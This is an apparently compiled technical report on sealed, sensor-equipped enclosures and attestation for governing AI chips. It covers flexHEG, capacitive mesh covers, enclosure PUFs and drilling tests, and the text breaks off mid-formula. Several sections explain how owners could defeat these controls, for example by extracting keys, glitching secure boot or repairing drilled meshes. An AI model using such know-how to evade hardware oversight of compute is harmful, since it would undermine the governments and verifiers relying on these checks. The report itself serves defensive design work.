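# Tamper-resistant enclosures with electrical sensors for governing AI chips

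## Why put an AI chip in a sealed enclosure with sensors?

A tamper-resistant enclosure is a sealed housing that protects electronics from people with physical access to them. Makers of cryptographic equipment have built such housings for decades, for customers such as banks. Since 2024, several research groups have proposed something similar for governing AI chips, the processors that do the calculations for AI models. A government or a treaty partner may want to know where a chip is or how its owner has used it, and the most direct source for both facts is the chip's own record. But the chip is in the owner's building, and the owner may have good reason to falsify that record. An enclosure with electrical sensors should make falsification difficult, detectable or self-defeating.

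As of December 2026, nobody has publicly reported running AI accelerators in a sealed enclosure with sensors for governance. The field consists of designs and of measurements on other hardware, most of which is much smaller and runs much cooler than an AI chip.

### Inside an AI server

Most AI accelerators are graphics processors (GPUs) adapted for data centres. The silicon with the arithmetic circuits shares a package with stacks of high-bandwidth memory, which hold the model's weights (the numbers it has learned) and intermediate results while a job runs. The package sits on a circuit board. The chip gets its current through the power delivery network, which is made up of regulators, capacitors, wiring and the chip's own metal layers. The current is large enough that a single Nvidia B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts of heat, according to *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled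 Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025).

A chip also needs links to other chips, because no single chip can train a large model in a reasonable time. Meta trained the largest version of its Llama 3 model on 16,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. An H100 exchanges roughly 3 terabytes of data a second with its own memory, 900 gigabytes a second with nearby chips over Nvidia's NVLink connection, and 128 gigabytes a second with the wider network.

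Two less visible parts, the firmware and the secret keys, matter most for governance. Firmware is the low-level code that runs the device. A check called secure boot is supposed to reject any firmware that lacks the manufacturer's cryptographic signature. The secret keys are long numbers in the chip's protected memory that it can use to sign its own messages.

Petrie and Aarne use Nvidia's NVL72 rack as their reference design. It holds 72 GPUs in 18 compute trays. Each tray has two boards, and each board carries two GPUs, an ordinary processor to direct them and two network cards. Separate trays of switches connect all 72 GPUs, while the network cards connect the rack to others in the data centre. A small management computer monitors the physical state of the equipment over its own network. A designer can seal the chip, the board, the tray, the rack or, in the extreme case that Petrie and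 Aarne mention, the entire data centre. A larger enclosure needs less tailoring to a particular chip, but a single breach exposes more chips.

### What a chip might have to prove

A prover is the party that shows it is complying with a rule, and a verifier is the party that checks. A hardware-enabled mechanism is any function in or attached to a chip that helps check compliance or enforces the rule directly. Three examples cover most of its proposed uses.

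Verifying a chip's location is the most topical use. A server in a known place sends the chip a challenge, the chip signs a reply with its key, and the server times the exchange. No signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a reply that arrives ten milliseconds after the challenge was sent comes from at most 1,500 kilometres away. Interest in location comes mainly from export controls. On 30 November 2026 Nvidia said it would require some overseas cloud providers to verify the identity and location of their chips with its Fleet Intelligence tool, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*.

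A verifier may also want to know how much computation the owner has done. A 2023 US executive order called for developers to report any model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. To support such a rule, a meter on the chip would count clock cycles or another measure of activity, and the chip would sign the total. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) calls this compute accounting.

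A licence controls the chip instead of describing it. It is a signed file that permits a set amount of work on one named device. The chip checks the signature, rejects a licence it has already used, and slows down or stops once its meter shows that the permitted work is done. Intel already sells licences that unlock extra functions on some of its processors. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes spreading thousands of redundant security blocks through the accelerator, so that an attacker would have to defeat many of them. The idea is at an early stage in US politics. Representative Bill Foster plans a bill for 2027 that would require advanced processors to verify a licence before going online, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026).

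### Attestation and its weak point

All three examples depend on attestation, a cryptographically signed statement by a device about its identity, software or activity. In the procedure O'Gara and colleagues describe, a security module on the chip first generates a pair of keys. The private key never leaves the module, and the verifier receives the public key in advance. The chip then collects measurements, such as which firmware it has loaded or how many cycles it has run, ideally inside a trusted execution environment, a region of the processor that the rest of the system cannot read or change. The module signs the measurements with the private key. The verifier uses the public key to confirm that the signature is genuine and that nobody has changed the message on the way.

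The signature shows the verifier only that a holder of the private key signed this message, not that the key is still inside the right chip or that the meter counted correctly.

An owner who extracts the chip's private key can load it onto a second device, which can stay in a permitted country and answer every location challenge on time while the real chip is used elsewhere. O'Gara and colleagues therefore conclude that location checks need private keys that the owner cannot read. An owner can also leave the key alone and interfere with the meter, so that the chip puts a valid signature on a false total. Firmware can be attacked by disturbing the supply voltage at the exact moment when secure boot checks a signature. On a device without countermeasures, the check may then pass when it should fail.

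Stronger cryptography does not close these gaps, because it assumes that the key is secret and the input is genuine. Both assumptions depend on physical security, and today's AI chips do little to protect against tampering by their owners. In 2025, Nvidia did not claim that its confidential computing, which shields customers' data while a chip processes it, could withstand sophisticated physical tampering. One reason is that chip security was developed to protect users from outsiders, whereas here, as O'Gara and colleagues point out, the user may be the attacker.

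Some rules, however, don't need a sealed enclosure. Petrie and Aarne think attestation by software on existing chips may be enough for domestic regulation, where a company would struggle to hide a major effort to defeat the attestation. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) likewise treats special governance hardware as one point on a spectrum, and says that existing trusted execution environments provide, or nearly provide, several of its functions. The case for an enclosure is strongest where the owner has money, skill, time and unrestricted access to the machine.

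### Resistant, evident, responsive

Three terms describe what an enclosure can do, though the literature does not always distinguish them. A small steel box around the meter that counts a chip's operations can illustrate the differences. The owner wants to open the box and lower the count.

A *tamper-resistant* box makes interference slower, harder or more expensive. If it has thick welded walls, for example, the owner needs a day with cutting tools to open it instead of a minute with a screwdriver. The maker can also make the box *tamper-evident* by adding a seal with a random pattern that nobody can reproduce and keeping a photograph of it. The owner can still get in, but an inspector who compares the seal with the photograph will notice. This helps only if someone inspects or checks the box afterwards. To make the box *tamper-responsive*, the maker runs a fine wire through the walls and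 connects it to a battery-powered circuit. If the owner cuts the wire, the circuit erases the chip's signing key before the owner can reach the meter. The owner can then change the meter's reading, but the chip can no longer sign it.

One box can have all three properties. Some designs are also hard to classify, such as those that derive the key from the electrical properties of the wall, so that damage to the wall destroys the key without any alarm. Several proposals use the word "tamper-proof" freely, but it is best read as an ambition. O'Gara and colleagues reserve it for measures that no relevant attacker could defeat.

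The property a verifier needs depends on how the owner would cheat. A covert adversary cheats only if it expects to stay undetected. A company under domestic regulation is usually a covert adversary, because it has a reputation to protect and employees who might talk. Such a company may still try to cheat. Petrie and Aarne cite the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which dozens of employees helped modify cars to pass tests. Random inspections and a tamper-evident seal make it hard for such a company to cheat on a large scale, because it can open a few boxes and report the chips as lost but cannot plausibly claim to have lost thousands.

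An overt adversary, such as a state that withdraws from a treaty, breaks the rules openly. The prospect of a later inspection will not deter it, and a broken seal will not stop it from using the chips. The enclosure therefore has to respond at once, and erasing a key may not be enough if the chip can still compute without it. The protection needed also depends on how many devices an attacker must open. A thief who wants a model's weights may need to open only one, but an owner who wants to escape a licensing scheme may have to open thousands or even millions, which makes the cost per device decisive.

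### From bank modules to flexHEG

These proposals build on the cryptographic module, a small sealed computer that stores keys and performs operations with them, and they use terms that were established for such modules well before being applied to AI. Banks use these modules to protect card PINs and payments. The US federal standard for them is NIST's *Security Requirements for Cryptographic Modules* (2019), known as FIPS 140-3. According to the testing company atsec (2019), its physical requirements start with ordinary production-grade parts, then add tamper evidence, then tamper detection and response on covers and doors, and at the highest level an envelope that detects tampering. AMD's guide *Physical Security* explains that a response should immediately erase the module's unprotected secrets, and that the highest level extends detection and response to the entire enclosure.

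In January 2024, *Secure, Governable Chips*, a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, proposed a hardened security module on every high-performance data-centre AI chip. The module would stop the chip from working unless its firmware and, where required, its licence were up to date. The report distinguished between minimally, covertly and openly adversarial settings and recommended proceeding in stages: firmware updates at once, tamper-evident devices next, and "tamper-proofing" in later generations. It estimated that leading firms could achieve adequate hardware security with 18 months to four years of complex work. Ten days later, the research organisation RAND published a working paper by Gabriel Kulp and colleagues that proposed metered licences and fixed groups of chips that could communicate quickly only with one another.

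These early texts treat the enclosure as secondary, and so does CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain*, a working paper from December 2024. Its appendix lists tamper-resistant enclosures, along with security modules and trusted execution environments, among the security features that support other mechanisms. According to the paper, an enclosure can deter tampering without being impenetrable, provided that tampering is expensive or might destroy the chip.

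The enclosure has a much larger role in flexHEG, short for flexible hardware-enabled guarantees. The concept comes from David Dalrymple of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), and it first appeared in detail in August 2024. A short memo, *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024), required that nobody be able to bypass the check, even by highly sophisticated tampering, without permanently disabling the chip. According to the memo, a consolidated research effort could produce compelling prototypes by the end of 2025. An interim report from the same month, *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024), described a proof of concept that was being built from off-the-shelf parts for less than $5,000 a unit and would not meet all the security requirements.

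A three-part study for ARIA followed in April 2025. Its first part, *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025), describes the design in its current form, which has two main components.

The **guarantee processor** is a small general-purpose computer that ideally sits between the AI chip and the outside world and monitors the data and instructions passing in both directions. It checks the chip's activity against agreed rules and signs the result. This need not reveal trade secrets. For instance, it can certify that a model took less than a given amount of computation without disclosing the exact figure. Its design would be open source, so that parties who distrust each other could inspect it. The owners of the rules, which might be one company or a quorum of states, could change them through signed updates.

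The **secure enclosure** surrounds the AI chip, its memory and the guarantee processor. If its sensors detect an intrusion, it wipes the secrets inside, including the key that signs the certificates. The detection circuit would be separate from the guarantee processor to address buyers' concern that someone could trigger the wipe remotely.

Neither component is of much use alone. An owner could rewire an unenclosed board around the guarantee processor, and an enclosure without the processor would protect a chip that has nothing to certify. The 2025 version of flexHEG is less demanding than the 2024 design, in which a detected intrusion always destroyed the accelerator. Destruction is now an option for cases in which a rule must bind future use. This change brings flexHEG closer to what engineers might build soon but weakens its protection against an overt adversary.

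### Three questions for the sensors

"Sensors" can mean several things in these proposals. A verifier might hope to use electrical measurements to answer three questions.

A sensor that checks whether the enclosure's wall is intact belongs in or on the wall. It could be a mesh of fine conductive traces whose resistance or capacitance changes when somebody drills through it. Engineers have long protected cryptographic modules this way, though those devices give off far less heat than AI chips.

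To check that the hardware inside is unchanged, the verifier needs electrical readings from the board and its power delivery network, and a reference measurement taken when the hardware was trustworthy. An intact wall is not enough, because somebody may have altered the board before the enclosure was closed, or worked through an opening for cables or coolant. The evidence on whether this works comes from experiments in which researchers make a known alteration and see whether the readings shift.

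*Is the use permitted?* An owner can train a forbidden model without tampering with the chip or its enclosure. Power consumption, network traffic and the chip's internal counters may give clues about what kind of work the chip is doing. Petrie and Aarne value power readings in particular, because they are hard to falsify without physical modifications, and an existing flexHEG prototype records them at high resolution. Research on this question, such as *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026), has to show that the readings can distinguish workloads, even when the owner tries to disguise them.

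The three questions therefore need different sensors and depend on different evidence. A mesh cannot show which model the owner is training, and a power trace would probably not reveal a hole in the enclosure wall.

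## How can an enclosure detect that its wall has been breached?

A drill that goes through a conductive mesh in the enclosure's wall cuts or displaces some of the mesh's traces, and a circuit inside the enclosure can measure the effect. Two main designs use this measurement. In battery-backed monitoring, the circuit measures the traces continuously and erases the secret key as soon as a reading is abnormal. In an enclosure PUF (physically unclonable function), the wall's random manufacturing differences serve as a device-specific secret. The circuit derives the key from the wall each time the device starts instead of storing it, so a damaged wall gives the wrong key.

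### What damage does to the readings

The resistance of a trace is

*R* = *ρL*/*A*

where *ρ* is the resistivity of the material, *L* the length of the trace and *A* its cross-section. Consider a copper trace, 100 micrometres wide and 24 micrometres thick, that runs back and forth across a wall for 10 metres. Its resistance is about 71 ohms. If a drill cuts it, the current stops and the resistance becomes practically infinite. If a metal tool joins two neighbouring runs of the trace, it creates a short circuit, and the current skips the stretch between them. Skipping one metre lowers the reading to 64 ohms.

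Some damage barely affects resistance. Pushing a trace aside without stretching it leaves its length and cross-section unchanged, so the reading stays at 71 ohms. A nick that removes half the width over one millimetre adds only 0.007 ohms. Warming the copper by one degree Celsius adds nearly 0.3 ohms, about 40 times as much, so a circuit that tolerates ordinary changes in temperature will miss the nick.

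Capacitance depends more on position. Two conductors with an insulator between them form a capacitor, and in the simplest model its capacitance is

*C* = *εA*/*d*

where *A* is now the area over which the conductors overlap, *d* is the distance between them and *ε* is a property of the insulator, its permittivity. In a cover built by Immler, Obermaier and colleagues (2019), in *Secure Physical Enclosures from Covers with Tamper-Resistance*, traces 100 micrometres wide cross one another with 12 micrometres of plastic between them. The formula gives roughly 25 femtofarads for each crossing (a femtofarad is a millionth of a billionth of a farad). That is close to the average of 27 that the team obtained from its measurements.

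If an attacker moves one electrode so that the gap grows from 12 to 13 micrometres, the capacitance there falls by about 8%. A cut disconnects all the crossings beyond it and removes their area from the capacitor. A short circuit between the two electrodes lets current flow directly from one to the other, so they no longer act as a capacitor.

Capacitance is also harder to fake than resistance. An attacker can measure the resistance of a trace, solder in a resistor of the same value and then cut the trace away. To do the same with capacitance, the attacker would have to match a few femtofarads, but even a very fine measuring probe adds more than 20.

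### Setting the threshold

A monitoring circuit compares each reading with the reference measurement and raises an alarm if the difference exceeds a threshold. The threshold must be larger than the random noise in the readings and smaller than the change that real damage causes.

The Immler cover's circuit takes 128 readings in 38.4 milliseconds, or about 3,300 a second, with a typical noise (standard deviation) of 1.7 femtofarads. If the noise is normally distributed and the readings are independent, noise alone would exceed a threshold of 3.29 standard deviations once in a thousand readings, causing about three false alarms a second. A threshold of six standard deviations would give one false alarm about every two days, and seven would give one in nearly four years. Seven standard deviations are still only 12 femtofarads, less than half the capacitance of a single crossing, so noise is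 manageable on one device. A data centre with thousands of devices would need a wider margin.

Temperature is a bigger problem. *Tamper Resistance*, a chapter in Ross Anderson's textbook *Security Engineering*, ranks it as the worst source of false alarms in cryptographic modules, ahead of vibration, power surges and electromagnetic interference. Setting the threshold high enough that weather never triggers an alarm would let real damage go undetected. However, heat shifts all the sensors slowly and in a similar way, while a drill acts suddenly in one place. A circuit can therefore subtract the average reading of a group of sensors from each sensor's reading, or trigger an alarm when any one reading changes too fast.

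### Battery-backed monitoring and the IBM 4758

In the earliest bank modules, the sensor was a switch under the lid. Opening the lid cut power to the key memory, which erased the keys, but an attacker could avoid the switch by cutting through the casing. In the mid-1980s, IBM's µABYSS prototype therefore had loops of thin nichrome wire wound around the electronics and set in epoxy, so that drilling, etching or laser cutting should break the wire. According to *Tamper Resistance*, an attacker could still slowly wear away the epoxy with a sandblaster until the wires showed, then connect bypasses around them.

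For its 4753 module, IBM replaced the loose wire with a membrane printed with a pattern of conductive ink. The next product, the 4758, was a plug-in card for servers, released in August 1997. Weingart (1999), in *4758 PCI Cryptographic Adapter/Secure Processor*, explained that the 4758 needed a new membrane because the older designs were either not good enough or not manufacturable. The new membrane was a urethane sheet with four overlapping zig-zag patterns of conductor. IBM embedded it in a chemically similar filling, so that an attacker who cut into the card would struggle to find the conductors, let alone bypass them. Beneath the membrane, aluminium shielding enclosed the card's computer and blocked radio emissions from its circuits.

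At the factory, IBM loaded the 4758 card with its first secrets and switched on the monitoring. A battery powered the sensing circuit and a small memory whenever the host server was off. If the circuit detected tampering, it erased this memory almost instantly. Smith and Weingart (1998), in *Building a High-Performance, Programmable Secure Coprocessor*, describe how software could protect much more data than the memory held by keeping a key there and storing the bulk of its data, encrypted with that key, in ordinary flash memory. Erasing the key made the encrypted data unreadable.

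Smith and Weingart decided against relying on visible evidence of tampering because they feared that an attacker could open a card, modify it and reassemble it well enough to fool even trained analysts. The 4758 later earned the first certificate at the top level of the US standard of the time, as Smith, Perez and colleagues report in *Validating a High-Performance, Programmable Secure Coprocessor*.

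This kind of monitoring must run continuously. IBM's security policy for the 4758 describes the card as protected for life from the moment it leaves the factory vault, but that protection lasts only as long as the battery does. IBM's brochure warned customers that removing the batteries without following the documented procedure would erase the card and make it inoperable.

Guarding against attacks that use cold also complicates shipping. Below about −20 °C, a common type of memory keeps its contents for several seconds after it loses power, so an attacker could freeze a module, cut it open and read the key before it faded. Good modules therefore treat extreme cold as an attack. But an aircraft hold can reach −40 °C, and Anderson recalls buying modules on eBay that arrived dead. Weingart, in *Physical Security Devices for Computer Subsystems* (2000), tells designers to allow for the temperatures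 a unit may encounter in transit. Manufacturers typically send such modules by priority shipping, in insulated boxes with gel packs.

The battery also limits how well the circuit can measure. Obermaier and Immler (2018) argue in *The Past, Present, and Future of Physical Security Enclosures* that the low power of a battery-backed circuit conflicts with sensitive measurement. For example, the measuring system of the Immler cover uses about 0.6 watts. A 10 watt-hour battery would run it for about 17 hours, but a bank module has to last for years. Battery-backed circuits therefore tend to make cruder checks, such as whether a trace is intact or its resistance is roughly right.

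Mesh quality varies widely between products. Immler and colleagues compared two modules they had available. The IBM 4765, a successor to the 4758, had an envelope made by Gore. On its most sensitive layer, the traces were at most 300 micrometres apart, and the pattern differed from device to device. HP's Atalla module had two covers with traces a millimetre wide and a millimetre apart, all forming a single loop, and contacts that opened if somebody prised the covers off. Manufacturers seldom publish such details. In *Tamper-Sensing Meshes in the Wild*, a talk at the GPN24 hacker conference, the hardware researcher jaseg said this lack of public information was the reason for surveying about 30 devices with such meshes.

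### How a wall can supply a key

Even meshes from the same production line differ slightly in the width, thickness and surface roughness of their traces. Each crossing therefore has a slightly different capacitance, which nobody can predict from the design. An enclosure PUF derives a key from these differences.

A cryptographic key must be exactly the same every time, but repeated measurements always vary. To get a stable key, the circuit measures the capacitances and removes any shift that affects a whole group of sensors. It then quantises each value by dividing the range into intervals and keeping only the number of the interval, called a symbol. An error-correcting code repairs the few symbols that have changed since the enclosure left the factory, using helper data that the factory stored in ordinary memory. The helper data should not reveal the key to someone who does not have the wall.

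*The Wiretap Channel for Capacitive PUF-Based Security Enclosures* (Garb, Xhemrishi and colleagues, 2022) uses a scheme called fuzzy commitment. For a simplified example, suppose a wall has five sensors with readings between 0 and 80 units. The circuit divides this range into eight intervals of 10 units, numbered 0 to 7. At the factory, a random number generator picks a secret digit, say 3. The code repeats it five times to give 3, 3, 3, 3, 3.

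The factory stores two helper numbers for each sensor. The first is the factory reading minus the centre of its interval. The circuit subtracts this number from later readings, so that each sensor has equal room for noise on both sides. The second is the number that the circuit must add to the symbol to get 3, wrapping from 7 back to 0. In the last two columns, each entry gives the new reading, the symbol it produces after the subtraction, and the recovered digit.

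| Sensor | Factory reading | Factory symbol | Distance from centre | Number to add | Normal start | After drilling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23 | 2 | −2 | 1 | 25 → 2 → **3** | 49 → 5 → **6** |
| 2 | 57 | 5 | +2 | 6 | 56 → 5 → **3** | 13 → 1 → **7** |
| 3 | 41 | 4 | −4 | 7 | 47 → 5 → **4** | 44 → 4 → **3** |
| 4 | 8 | 0 | +3 | 3 | 7 → 0 → **3** | 71 → 6 → **1** |
| 5 | 66 | 6 | +1 | 5 | 64 → 6 → **3** | 30 → 2 → **7** |

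At the normal start, sensor 3 has drifted by 6 units, more than half an interval, and gives a 4. The other four sensors give a 3, so the majority is right and the circuit recovers the secret. After the drilling, only sensor 3 gives a 3. The most common digit is now 7, and the circuit can't tell from the digits alone that this is wrong. It detects the error when it tries to decrypt the device's data with the result and fails. In the scheme of Garb and colleagues, that failure triggers the alarm and the erasure of any remaining secrets.

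A real enclosure uses many more sensors and better codes, because anyone could guess a single digit. But the toy version shares a weakness with real ones. Its code corrects any two wrong readings out of five, whatever the cause, so a careful attacker who damages only two sensors still gets the key. A code that can correct for more temperature drift may also correct for more damage.

### The Immler cover

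Immler and colleagues at the German research institute Fraunhofer AISEC, DSO National Laboratories in Singapore and the Technical University of Munich built batteryless covers of this design. They made 115 top covers, each 140 millimetres square and 243 micrometres thick, using the ordinary process for flexible circuit boards. A finished device would have one cover over the top of the board and one under the bottom, with a barrier built into the board to protect its edges.

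Each cover has five conductive layers. Two carry the electrodes, 16 that transmit a signal and 16 that receive it, and 12 micrometres of plastic separates these two layers. A grounded copper shield lies on each side of the pair, and the fifth layer holds the connectors. Every transmitting electrode crosses every receiving electrode about 1,800 times, which makes 256 sensors, each with a capacitance of roughly 50,000 femtofarads. The traces and the gaps between them are all 100 micrometres wide, so a hole 300 micrometres across is certain to cut at least one electrode of each kind.

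The useful manufacturing differences are tiny by comparison. They stay within about 132 femtofarads either way, less than 0.3% of the capacitance of a sensor. To isolate them, the circuit sends two sine waves of 33.3 kilohertz into a pair of neighbouring transmitting electrodes. The waves are equal in strength but opposite in phase, so the currents that reach a receiving electrode cancel except for the part due to the difference between the two capacitances. If that difference is Δ*C*, the remaining current is

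*I* = −j*ωV*Δ*C*

where *V* and *ω* are the amplitude and angular frequency of the signal and j marks a quarter-cycle shift in phase. The current is at most a few nanoamperes. The circuit amplifies it, records eight cycles and calculates the strength of the signal at exactly 33.3 kilohertz. Pairing the transmitting electrodes turns the 256 sensors into 128 differential values.

At start-up the circuit averages ten scans, which takes 384 milliseconds and cuts the noise from 1.7 to about 0.5 femtofarads. Across all the covers, the differential values had a standard deviation of about 30 femtofarads, far more than the noise. The team estimated that under ideal conditions a cover contains about 665 bits of entropy, so an attacker without it would face about 2<sup>665</sup> equally likely possibilities. Allowing for temperatures from −20 to +60 °C requires wider intervals, which reduce the entropy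 to about 4.2 bits for each of the 128 values, or about 540 bits in total, still far more than a 128-bit or 256-bit key requires.

The same electrodes detect tampering after the device has started. Between capacitance scans, the circuit checks that each electrode still conducts from end to end and does not touch its neighbours. It compares every differential value with those from start-up and the previous scan, to catch both large changes and sudden ones. It also measures each sensor's full capacitance, which the differential method cancels out, and raises an alarm if one differs from the average by more than 15%. Meanwhile, the circuit sends a randomised "heartbeat" signal to the protected computer. If a check fails, the heartbeat stops and the device erases its secrets.

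#### The drilling tests

Immler and colleagues then attacked their own covers with a rotary tool. The continuity check would have caught every hole that cut an electrode, so they switched it off to test what the capacitance measurements alone could detect.

A single 0.3-millimetre hole near the start of a transmitting electrode shifted 127 of the 128 values far enough to change their symbols. A hole at the centre of an electrode changed only 47 values, because the parts it cut off were more balanced. The team expects any unrepaired hole of this size to destroy at least the 23 values in one row and one column of the grid. At a cautious estimate of 3.46 bits per value, that removes about 80 bits of the key.

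They also tried to defeat the differential measurement by cutting both electrodes of a pair at the same point, so that the damage would cancel out. This reduced the largest shifts from more than 10,000 steps on the circuit's scale to just under 4,000, but an interval is only about 500 steps wide, so the measurement still detected the attack. The measurement of full capacitance also detected it.

Repairs were more successful. In one test, the team drilled a hole 5 millimetres across, large enough for a probe that picks up a chip's electromagnetic signals, and reconnected the four severed electrodes with ultra-thin copper wire. Only 18 values remained wrong, a loss of about 62 bits. In another test, they repaired a 0.3-millimetre hole and only 8 values remained wrong, a loss of about 28 bits. A computer can search through 2<sup>28</sup> possibilities in moments. The team accepts that, after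 losses this small, an attacker with access to all the measurement data could feasibly compute the key.

The tests favored the attackers. For the larger hole, the team had opened the chip's package in advance, left out the heat sink and repaired the inner electrodes before mounting the cover, which a real attacker could not do. The measurement of full capacitance still detected both repairs. A PUF is attractive because a wrong key protects the data even if an attacker controls every circuit in the device. After a skilled repair, however, the cover depended mostly on the capacitance alarm, which protects the data only if the chip that checks the readings is working properly.

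The team also looked for ways to read the key without touching the cover. X-ray images showed the mesh clearly through the copper shield, even in three dimensions, but they could not derive any capacitances from the images. They did not test patching one cover with a piece cut from another, because their laser could not cut the material.

#### Heat, humidity and age

The temperature tests cycled one measuring board and three covers between −20 and +60 °C in a climate chamber. After correction, the values in a representative group drifted by less than 130 steps, well inside an interval. Temperature typically pushed fewer than three to five values into the wrong interval, compared with 23 or more for an unrepaired hole. An attacker would do best to work at the temperature of the original factory measurement, where the error correction has no drift to correct and can instead correct the values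 changed by the damage.

To imitate ageing, the researchers repeatedly dried the covers at 110 °C and exposed them to 90 °C at 85% humidity. Most values returned to within 30 steps of where they had been. The exceptions were in the edge flaps, which were unsecured during the tests.

These are good results for a prototype made with standard technology, but they come from a small board without a powerful heat source. The covers tested in the climate chamber also lacked the resin filling that a finished product would have. The 2019 study left the final choice of error-correcting code to later work.

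### Later work on capacitive enclosures

A related design, an envelope, wraps around the whole device instead of covering part of it. Immler's group had presented the envelope in *B-TREPID* (2018), and later studies treat it together with the cover because both react to heat and drilling in the same way. The group also developed a sensor chip, about 5 millimetres square, that fits into the envelope and measures 16 values at once. It is smaller and faster than the original circuit but less accurate.

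*FORTRESS* (Garb, Obermaier and Ferres, 2021) covers the life of a complete product, combining the envelope and its sensor chip with a key management system and a shipping plan. The manufacturer or owner can enrol the device again, for example after transport, by taking a new reference measurement and creating a new key. The new reference accounts for harmless changes to the wall during shipping. Enrolment also becomes a security risk, because anyone who could enrol a damaged wall would make the damage part of the reference.

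In 2022, Garb, Xhemrishi and colleagues reanalyzed the measurements of the 115 covers to study how to correct noise without correcting damage. They found more temperature drift than the representative group had shown in the 2019 tests. At 60 °C, most values were up to 700 steps from their 20 °C values, and the largest change was 1,500 steps. With intervals 500 steps wide, heat alone would change many symbols.

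Drilling affects whole groups of sensors at once and spreads their values far more than heating does. After correction for group shifts, the analysed attack increased the standard deviation by 787 steps, while heating increased it by 207. An earlier proposal by Immler and Uppund uses part of this difference by correcting a symbol only if it has moved into a neighbouring interval. It leaves larger jumps uncorrected because they are more likely to come from an attack.

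Garb and colleagues borrowed a more elaborate idea from wiretapping theory. A sender can keep a message secret without a key if the eavesdropper's line is noisier than the intended receiver's. Here the receiver is the device with its wall intact, and the eavesdropper is an attacker who reads the same wall after drilling through it. Their code sorts the positions in a message by how reliably the device and the attacker can each read them. It puts the secret in positions that the device can read but the attacker mostly can't. It fills the positions that both can read with random values and those that neither can read with fixed values.

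In simulations based on the cover's measurements, this produced a 306-bit secret that the device failed to recover about once in a million starts at 20 °C. An attacker who drilled through the cover would still have to try about 2<sup>100</sup> possibilities, far more than the roughly 2<sup>28</sup> left by the repaired hole in the 2019 tests, although Garb and colleagues modelled drilling without repairs. The code also works only from +5 to +35 °C, a much narrower range than the one in the earlier tests. That range suits bank modules in a server room, but it would be hard to maintain in a cover close to an AI chip that gives off a kilowatt of heat.

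### Comparing and combining the two designs

| | Battery-backed monitoring | Enclosure PUF |
|---|---|---|
| **Loss of mains power** | The battery keeps the sensors and the key memory running | The key disappears, and the device derives it again at the next start |
| **Response to a breach** | Within about a millisecond, whether the device is on or off | At the next start, unless the device also has active sensors |
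| **Storage** | Ends when the battery runs out and the key is lost | Needs no battery, but the wall must still give nearly the same readings |
| **Manufacture** | Often a specialised mesh from a single supplier | Standard flexible circuit board in the Immler cover, with individual enrolment of each device |

According to Immler and colleagues, manufacturers had discontinued a once common type of mesh cover and envelope by 2019. A governance scheme that needs hundreds of thousands of enclosures would be vulnerable to such a discontinuation if it depended on a single product.

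The PUF's biggest drawback is its response time. Petrie and Aarne note that generating the key may take seconds, which is too slow to stop some attacks, while active sensing can react in about a millisecond. The Immler cover needs less than half a second for its start-up measurement, but the exact figure makes little difference because a device that is already running has its key in memory, and an attacker who breaks in then does not have to wait for a restart. Even a millisecond may be too long in an extreme case. Weingart's 2000 survey describes shaped explosive charges that penetrate at up to 25,000 feet per second. At that speed, a jet crosses 10 centimetres in about 13 microseconds and could disable the erasing circuit before it reacts.

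Petrie and Aarne also point out that a PUF hides the key only until the device uses it. To decrypt anything, the circuit has to move the key across data lines and hold it in registers, the small stores inside a processor. An attacker who can reach either with a fine probe or a suitable laser can read the key. Some PUFs can generate many different keys, so the device doesn't have to expose the same one repeatedly. This does not help much with stored data, which the device has to decrypt with the same key every time. The better defence is to arrange the wall so that nobody can reach the data lines without destroying the PUF first.

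Both problems arise while the device is running and has plenty of power for active sensing. A PUF is most useful when the device is off and may have no power. This is why the two designs work well together, and why the Immler cover already uses one set of electrodes for both. An AI server in a data centre runs most of the time, so its sensors could draw on the main supply and measure far more precisely than those in a battery-powered bank module. The PUF would protect the key during transport, storage and power cuts. The enclosure would still need a small energy reserve to erase the key if an attacker unplugged the server and immediately started drilling.

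Without a battery, the enclosure can't monitor its wall while the power is off, so a patient attacker can spend weeks on repairs like those in the drilling tests. Petrie and Aarne suggest a battery to keep the sensors working without external power. Even a crude continuity check would then force the attacker to bridge each trace before cutting it, on a live circuit where one mistake would erase the key. But a battery would also bring back the limited shelf life and the risk of false alarms in a cold aircraft hold.

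## Can electrical measurements show that the hardware inside has been altered?

Electrical measurements can often reveal altered hardware on small circuit boards in a laboratory. An added chip, a replaced part or a needle pushed through the lid changes how the equipment responds to an electrical signal. Researchers have measured such changes by sending signals into the power delivery network (PDN), which connects to almost every component on a board, and by sending radio waves through the air inside the case. In both methods, a monitor compares the response with a reference measurement. These methods measure the contents of the enclosure, whereas a mesh detects only damage to the wall. None of the studies described below reports a test on a data-centre accelerator.

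### How an alteration changes the power delivery network

Impedance is the equivalent of resistance for alternating current. At a frequency *f* it is

*Z*(*f*) = *V*(*f*)/*I*(*f*)

where *V*(*f*) is the alternating voltage across the network and *I*(*f*) is the current that flows. Measuring it at many frequencies gives a curve called the impedance profile.

Different parts of the PDN shape this curve at different frequencies. The voltage regulator and the large capacitors on the board dominate at low frequencies, while the small ceramic capacitors and the board's wiring matter most in the middle range. Every capacitor also has a little inductance, a tendency to oppose changes in current, which stops it from working as a capacitor as the frequency rises. This happens to large capacitors first. At the highest frequencies, as Monfared, Safa and Tajik explain in *ChipletQuake* (2025), the curve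 depends mostly on the smallest structures, which are the metal and transistors of the chip itself and the interposer, a layer of silicon that connects several chips in one package.

*Counterfeit Chip Detection using Scattering Parameter Analysis* (Safa, Mosavirik and Tajik, 2023) puts the upper limit for parts outside the chip at a few tens of megahertz. But the flat copper sheets that carry power through a board can resonate at much higher frequencies, so a change to the board may also show up at those frequencies.

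A capacitor stops behaving like one around its resonant frequency,

*f* = 1/(2π√(*LC*))

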